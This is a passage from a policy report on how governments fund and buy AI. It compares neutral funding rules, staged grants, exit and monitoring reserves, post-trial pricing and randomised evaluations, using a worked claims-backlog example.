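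GSA already does some of this through USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several AI models. The contracts set out who owns the data and limit how much vendors can see of what staff type. GSA also repeats the same performance tests on the leading models over time, which few agencies could afford to do themselves. It does this partly to judge whether new versions are worth their often higher prices.

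In autumn 2026 GSA also issued its common contract clause for AI purchases. An earlier draft would have guaranteed that agencies could take their work to another supplier. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the draft were relieved to see the clause issued but worried about how it would work in practice.

Central testing has limits because a model can do well in general tests and still misread one agency's claim forms. GAO reports that OMB wants agencies that run independent tests to use data as close as possible to what the system will process in use, and to keep the test data from the vendor. For many systems, only the agency has such data. A shared contract can give the agency the right to run these tests, but the agency still needs staff to do so.

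Supporters can also cite the earlier argument that approved tools are safer than those staff would otherwise use without permission. That argument is stronger for chatbots than for agents, because an employee can't easily connect a personal agent to the benefits system. When a fund pays to connect an agent, it mostly adds a new risk, and the agent has to be useful enough to justify that risk.

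## How can funding be made neutral between AI and other options?

Funders can remove much of the bias towards AI by changing what their money can be spent on and when they release it. Governments have tried several of these changes but have rarely measured whether they led public bodies to make better choices.

### Letting the money pay for staff

A fund can favour AI even if its rules don't mention AI. In the claims-backlog example, AI triage brings £1.2m in benefits and costs £0.9m, while a simpler form and temporary clerks bring £1.0m and cost £0.4m. The form and clerks are therefore worth £0.3m more to the public. The table shows what each option is worth to the agency, in millions of pounds, under five funds open to any solution.

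| What the fund pays | AI triage | Form and clerks | Agency picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 of any cost | 0.9 | 1.0 | Form and clerks |
| Up to 0.6, but no salaries | 0.9 | 0.7 | AI |
| Every cost, without limit | 1.2 | 1.0 | AI |
| Half of every cost | 0.75 | 0.8 | Form and clerks |
| A flat 0.6, and the agency keeps what is left | 0.9 | 1.2 | Form and clerks |

The first fund covers the whole cost of the form and clerks but only two thirds of the cost of AI, so the agency rightly chooses the form and clerks. If the fund excluded salaries, it would cover the £0.1m redesign of the form but not the clerks, and the agency would buy AI.

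Paying for everything isn't neutral either, because an agency that bears no costs has no reason to consider them and chooses the option with the larger benefit. In this example, the agency chooses AI once the limit rises above £0.7m, or once the fund pays more than 60% of every cost. Only the flat sum keeps the full £0.3m gap between the options, but it gives the agency £0.2m more than the form and clerks cost.

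Funders have good reasons to exclude salaries. An agency could use the grant to pay people it already employs, and permanent posts still cost money after the grant ends. A funder could limit both risks by paying only for fixed-term posts that add to last year's headcount, though someone would have to verify that number.

Upkeep raises a similar problem. The UK government reports that Estonia budgets for maintenance when it approves a new system, at 20% of the capital cost over a five-year life. If that is a single allowance, the claims agency would set aside £0.12m for a system that costs £0.3m to run for three years. If it is yearly, the agency would set aside £0.36m over those three years, which is enough. GOV.UK Notify, a UK service that sends messages for public bodies, had funding for continuous operation rather than for a single project, so its team could adapt it quickly in the pandemic.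 This cost less than the earlier plan to have a vendor build an alert system.

### Asking for a solution to a problem

A ministry could invite agencies to bid for funding to decide claims within 60 days, rather than for funding to use AI in claims handling. Agencies could then qualify without adding AI. In *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026), the Open Contracting Partnership, which works on public procurement, similarly recommends buying outcomes rather than a specific technology because AI is changing so fast.

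The best evidence on open calls comes from the US Air Force, which gives research grants to small firms. It traditionally specified what it wanted in detail, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. It later added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared narrow winners with narrow losers among 2,283 firms that had never won such a grant. Winning an open grant raised a firm's chance of later getting an ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 17% in the sample. Such a contract was the sign that the military had adopted the firm's technology. Winning a grant for a specified need had no such effect and mainly made firms more likely to win further grants from the same programme.

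This evidence is strong, but it addresses a rather different question. The Air Force was paying firms to invent things, and its open calls named no problem to solve. Howell and colleagues also count the adoption of new technology as success, so their study can't show whether open calls help a buyer who doesn't need new technology. Part of their explanation probably applies here, though. Firms knew of useful technologies that the Air Force didn't, and a claims office is similarly likely to know things about its own forms that a ministry's AI team doesn't.

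Neutral competitions can also cost more than separate ones for each technology. Fabra and Montero (2023), in *Technology-Neutral Versus Technology-Specific Procurement*, find that neither type is always best. If solar power costs €30 a unit and wind costs €50, a government that wants both and offers a single price must pay solar firms €20 a unit more than they need. Summarising the research, EnergyEcoLab (2023) reports that well-designed separate auctions would do better for Spanish renewables, but that this may not hold where the technologies' costs differ less or the government cares less about limiting firms' profits. A fund that reimburses actual costs mostly avoids overpaying. The flat £0.6m in the table doesn't, although there the extra money stays with a public body.

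A more serious objection is that neutral calls can favour what applicants already do. A council that has always cleared backlogs with overtime will probably ask for more overtime, so nobody learns whether AI would have been better. The EU's pandemic recovery fund had a similar problem, even though it reserved some of its money for digital projects. Some member states put smaller shares of their money into the digital areas where they were weakest, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors believes recovery plan missed opportunity*. A funder could ask every applicant to cost at least one approach it hasn't used before, such as AI or a shorter form.

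### Pricing the best alternative

Many officials already have some duty to compare options, but they often do so too late to affect the decision. The UK government's review of digital spending found that policy teams tend to bring in digital experts after settling on a single "pre-preferred" option, and that business cases often consider only one supplier. The review recommended involving the experts earlier. That should widen the choice of software, but the head of the claims team may be better placed than the digital experts to suggest an option that needs no software.

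A funder could go further and require applicants to price the best option without AI and explain why they rejected it. In the claims example, whoever approves the grant would then see the £0.6m option. The people who would run the alternative should ideally write that part of the bid, since a team that wants to build an AI system has little reason to make a strong case for using clerks.

The main cost of comparing the options is delay. The form and clerks are worth £0.6m over three years, so each month of waiting loses about £17,000. A comparison that takes a month and £20,000 of analysts' time therefore costs about £37,000. Choosing the wrong option loses £0.3m, so the comparison is worth doing if it has at least a one in eight chance of correcting the decision. If it takes six months, it costs £120,000 and needs at least a two in five chance.

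For small projects, even a month may be too long. *If government is serious about digital transformation and AI* (King, 2024) notes that the UK had committed £32m to nearly 100 AI projects, or less than £350,000 each. A single page with two costed options would probably be enough for most of these. For its largest projects, the Treasury planned to strengthen the requirement to publish business cases, which would at least let outsiders see whether anyone had considered an alternative.

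### Rules for AI in competitive grants

Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* sets out a fuller set of rules for US federal grants. The federation, a policy research group, wants agencies to:

- make applicants disclose plans to use AI, in more detail where the use is risky
- state any AI-related scoring criteria plainly, so that applicants don't have to infer them from the programme's description
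- put people who understand the relevant kind of AI on the panels that judge bids
- monitor what winners do with AI, and cut off or take back money after repeated or serious violations.

Clear scoring criteria would do the most to reduce bias toward AI, because applicants who know that AI earns no points have less reason to add it. Requiring applicants to disclose AI would also help, since judges can't ask whether a project needs AI unless they know it includes any. Illinois has proposed disclosure rules, with penalties, for its state grants.

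The federation acknowledges that heavy requirements could put off good applicants, and that disclosing every routine use of AI would soon become pointless paperwork. It adds that agencies may lack the staff to monitor grants, and that they almost never withhold money from recipients who break a programme's substantive rules.

Its proposal is mainly about AI that is faulty or harmful, and none of its recommendations requires comparing AI with an option that doesn't use it. An AI expert on the panel can judge whether a triage model is likely to work, but the panel would also want somebody who has run a claims office to judge whether the agency needs one.

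### Stages, and what happens after a stop

In March 2025 the UK government announced tests of four new ways to fund digital work. *Government to take a 'test and learn' approach with spending on AI* describes the approach for new technologies, which is the staged funding discussed earlier. The approach builds on the experience of GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot. If a team doesn't make progress, the government stops its funding and moves the money to something else.

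The other tests cover live services, where one budget pays for running and improving the service; portfolios of projects that share a business case; and plans to reduce the risks of old technology. The tests were due to start in April 2025, but according to the UK government's *Changing how we fund digital work*, pilots of the first three began that September, with departments including the tax authority and the NHS.

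The government hasn't reported any results on that page. Its *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers January to March, says only that the work continued. Officials plan to gather evidence in December 2026 and refine the models in March 2027. But the December exercise is a poor way to test whether staged funding works better than ordinary funding, because officials describe it as demonstrating the benefits of the new models and will draw on departments that used them.

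In theory, funding a project in stages can save a lot. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI triage system won't work, and that this would become clear after the first £0.1m of building. With staged funding, a failure would waste £0.1m instead of the full £0.6m, so the average saving is 40% of £0.5m, or £0.2m.

A team will admit failure more readily if it doesn't lose its funding as a result. Under the UK model, a claims agency whose AI pilot disappoints loses its funding and still has its backlog, so it has a reason to present the pilot as progress. It does this at regular showcases, where a half-working chatbot may well impress people more than a good form. A better rule would let the agency keep the remaining £0.5m for its second choice, the form and clerks. These cost only £0.4m, so the fund could pay for them in full and get £0.1m back.

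Promises to stop weak projects can also be hard to keep. In *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025), which introduced a set of AI projects across government, GDS promised to "quickly halt underperforming projects". Its account of the lessons ten months later doesn't mention halting any. The government did close some internal AI pilots that spring, but it did so to free its experts for other work.

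Older funds that pay in stages offer little more evidence. The US Technology Modernization Fund releases money in stages, and GAO found that 24 of its 68 projects expected to save a total of $1.06bn. By June 2025, 11 projects had saved $13.5m in total. Many projects expect their savings later, so a funder that waited for proof of savings before each payment would stop almost every project, including good ones. Earlier signs, such as error rates in a live test, are a more practical basis for deciding whether to stop a project.

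The Australian state of New South Wales has a A$2.2bn Digital Restart Fund, which has supported more than 140 projects. Urbis' *Digital Restart Fund* describes an independent evaluation of how the fund operated, which relied on interviews and a survey but didn't test what the projects achieved. According to techpartner.news' *NSW Audit Office to look at IT systems, cyber security*, state auditors plan to check whether a sample of projects delivered their benefits, but only in 2026–28.

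### Money for checks and for leaving

A funder can reserve part of each grant for monitoring the AI system and for the cost of moving off it later. In the earlier example, the claims agency spent £1,200 a month checking 200 of the AI system's cases, or about £43,000 over three years. If moving the records out and retraining clerks cost another £50,000, the total would be roughly £93,000, about 16% of the £0.6m build cost. If the original estimate left these costs out, AI would be worth about £0.2m to the public, not £0.3m.

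The reserve should come out of the grant rather than be added to it. With the limit still at £0.6m, the agency has to cover the £93,000 itself, so AI is worth about £0.8m to it instead of £0.9m. If the funder pays the £93,000 on top of the grant, AI looks as cheap to the agency as it did before. The same rule should apply to clerks, because someone has to look for their mistakes too.

A reserve needs protection from cuts during the year. The UK's closest equivalent concerns old IT systems. PublicTechnology reports that MPs wanted business cases to explain how departments would handle problems caused by changing these systems, and that the science department's top official said the bidding process now includes this. An AI reserve would need checks like those the Treasury and GDS already make on money for old systems, but such checks would be out of proportion for a £50,000 pilot.

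### The price after the trial

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who criticised the one-dollar deals, proposes several terms to limit the damage from promotional prices. Vendors would have to commit in advance to a price for after the promotion ends and publish their full lifecycle terms as a condition of joining OneGov. Agencies would run structured pilots with set limits and track how dependent they were becoming. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, she urges agencies to settle these terms while the promotion lasts and to "build the capacity to walk away".

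A binding price would change the decision in the letter-writing example, because the official could see before the trial that the editor is $60,000 cheaper over three years. The agency might still run the trial, but it would have a reason to keep the editor in the meantime.

OneGov's first deals mostly did the opposite. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected vendors to base renewal prices on how much agencies had used the tools during the promotion. The agencies that rely most on a tool would then face the largest bills and have the least power to refuse them, though the pricing may be transparent. OpenAI's renewal terms appeared only in the last month of its original offer. They include a percentage discount on usage, which doesn't guarantee a price if the vendor can raise the undiscounted rate.

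AI prices have been falling quickly, so agencies should ask for a price ceiling rather than a fixed price, which would let them benefit if the market price dropped. A vendor that has to commit to a ceiling may offer a smaller discount, or none. Some agencies would then lose a cheap trial, although that would be no loss in the letter-writing case.

Small bodies can't negotiate like GSA, but they can ask vendors about prices and data. A checklist by Open Contracting Partnership (2026) tells buyers to ask a vendor who offers a free pilot what it usually charges, and to ask whether they can take their data with them if they leave. Its *Planning and procurement strategy tips* adds that buyers should budget for human oversight and for the full-scale price as well as the pilot price.

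One contract can fix only so much. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agrees with GSA that exit rights are weak and dependence on vendors is unchecked. But she argues that the draft clause tried to cover too much by combining buyer protections with sourcing rules and politically motivated demands on how models perform. A short clause on price, data and exit would be easier for a small agency to use.

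An exit plan should also cover what staff will use afterwards. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation hadn't approved. If an agency ends a trial without offering a replacement, some staff will probably keep using AI through personal accounts.

### Evaluation with a comparison group

Evaluation comes too late to change the first agency's choice, but it can improve the choices of later agencies. The UK government's review found that digital programmes often end without an evaluation. The government planned to provide expert help with evaluation for only a few high-value projects.

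A claims agency can't learn much on its own, because its backlog might have shrunk anyway. A fund with 40 similar agencies could learn more by offering them all the same money, choosing 20 at random to get AI triage, and giving the other 20 the form and clerks. If agencies' average waiting times normally have a standard deviation of about ten days, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about nine days. It would probably miss a difference of three days, but a gap that small might not justify the extra £0.5m that AI costs each agency.

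Some agencies will refuse a lottery that could leave them without AI. The funder could then let every office have AI eventually, but choose at random which ones start first and pay for clerks in those that wait.

Funders can get good evaluations if they insist on them. The US education department's Investing in Innovation Fund, which began in 2009, required grantees to have independent evaluations. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the department's research arm, 76% of the evaluations met its standards for study quality, but only 26% found at least one positive effect on students' results and no negative ones. The people running most AI funds couldn't tell whether their own success rate is higher or lower than that.

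### When the purpose is to learn about AI

Some funds are set up to find out what AI can do, and strict neutrality might leave them with too few AI projects to do so. Such a fund should be judged by whether public bodies learned enough from it to justify the cost, even if a simpler option would have served one of its projects better.

Innovation funds in international development work on a similar principle. Duflo and Kremer, in *Throwing good money after good*, describe funds that are open to many kinds of idea and award money in tiers based on evidence, with small grants for untested ideas and much larger ones for proven ideas. The Center for Global Development reports research suggesting that the early projects of one such fund, Development Innovation Ventures, produced at least $17 of social benefit for every dollar invested. Kremer co-founded the fund and is one of the researchers, so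 he isn't a neutral judge. Still, a few large successes can pay for many failures, and this applies to AI too, provided somebody measures which projects succeeded.

The UK's AI Exemplars programme was intended from the start as a way to learn. *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026) reports that departments could run pilots well but found it slow and expensive to expand them. Teams struggled to show value early, and departments repeatedly duplicated each other's work. GDS therefore plans to back fewer, larger AI projects and deal with shared obstacles centrally.

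Those lessons are useful, and the one about duplication could save money quickly, but they are mostly about how to get more AI into use. The account includes a count of more than 150,000 probation meetings that AI tools had summarised, which shows that staff used the tools but not what they did with any time they saved. It doesn't cover whether any exemplar did better than a simpler option would have. The government would want to know that before it replaces many small AI projects with a few very large ones.
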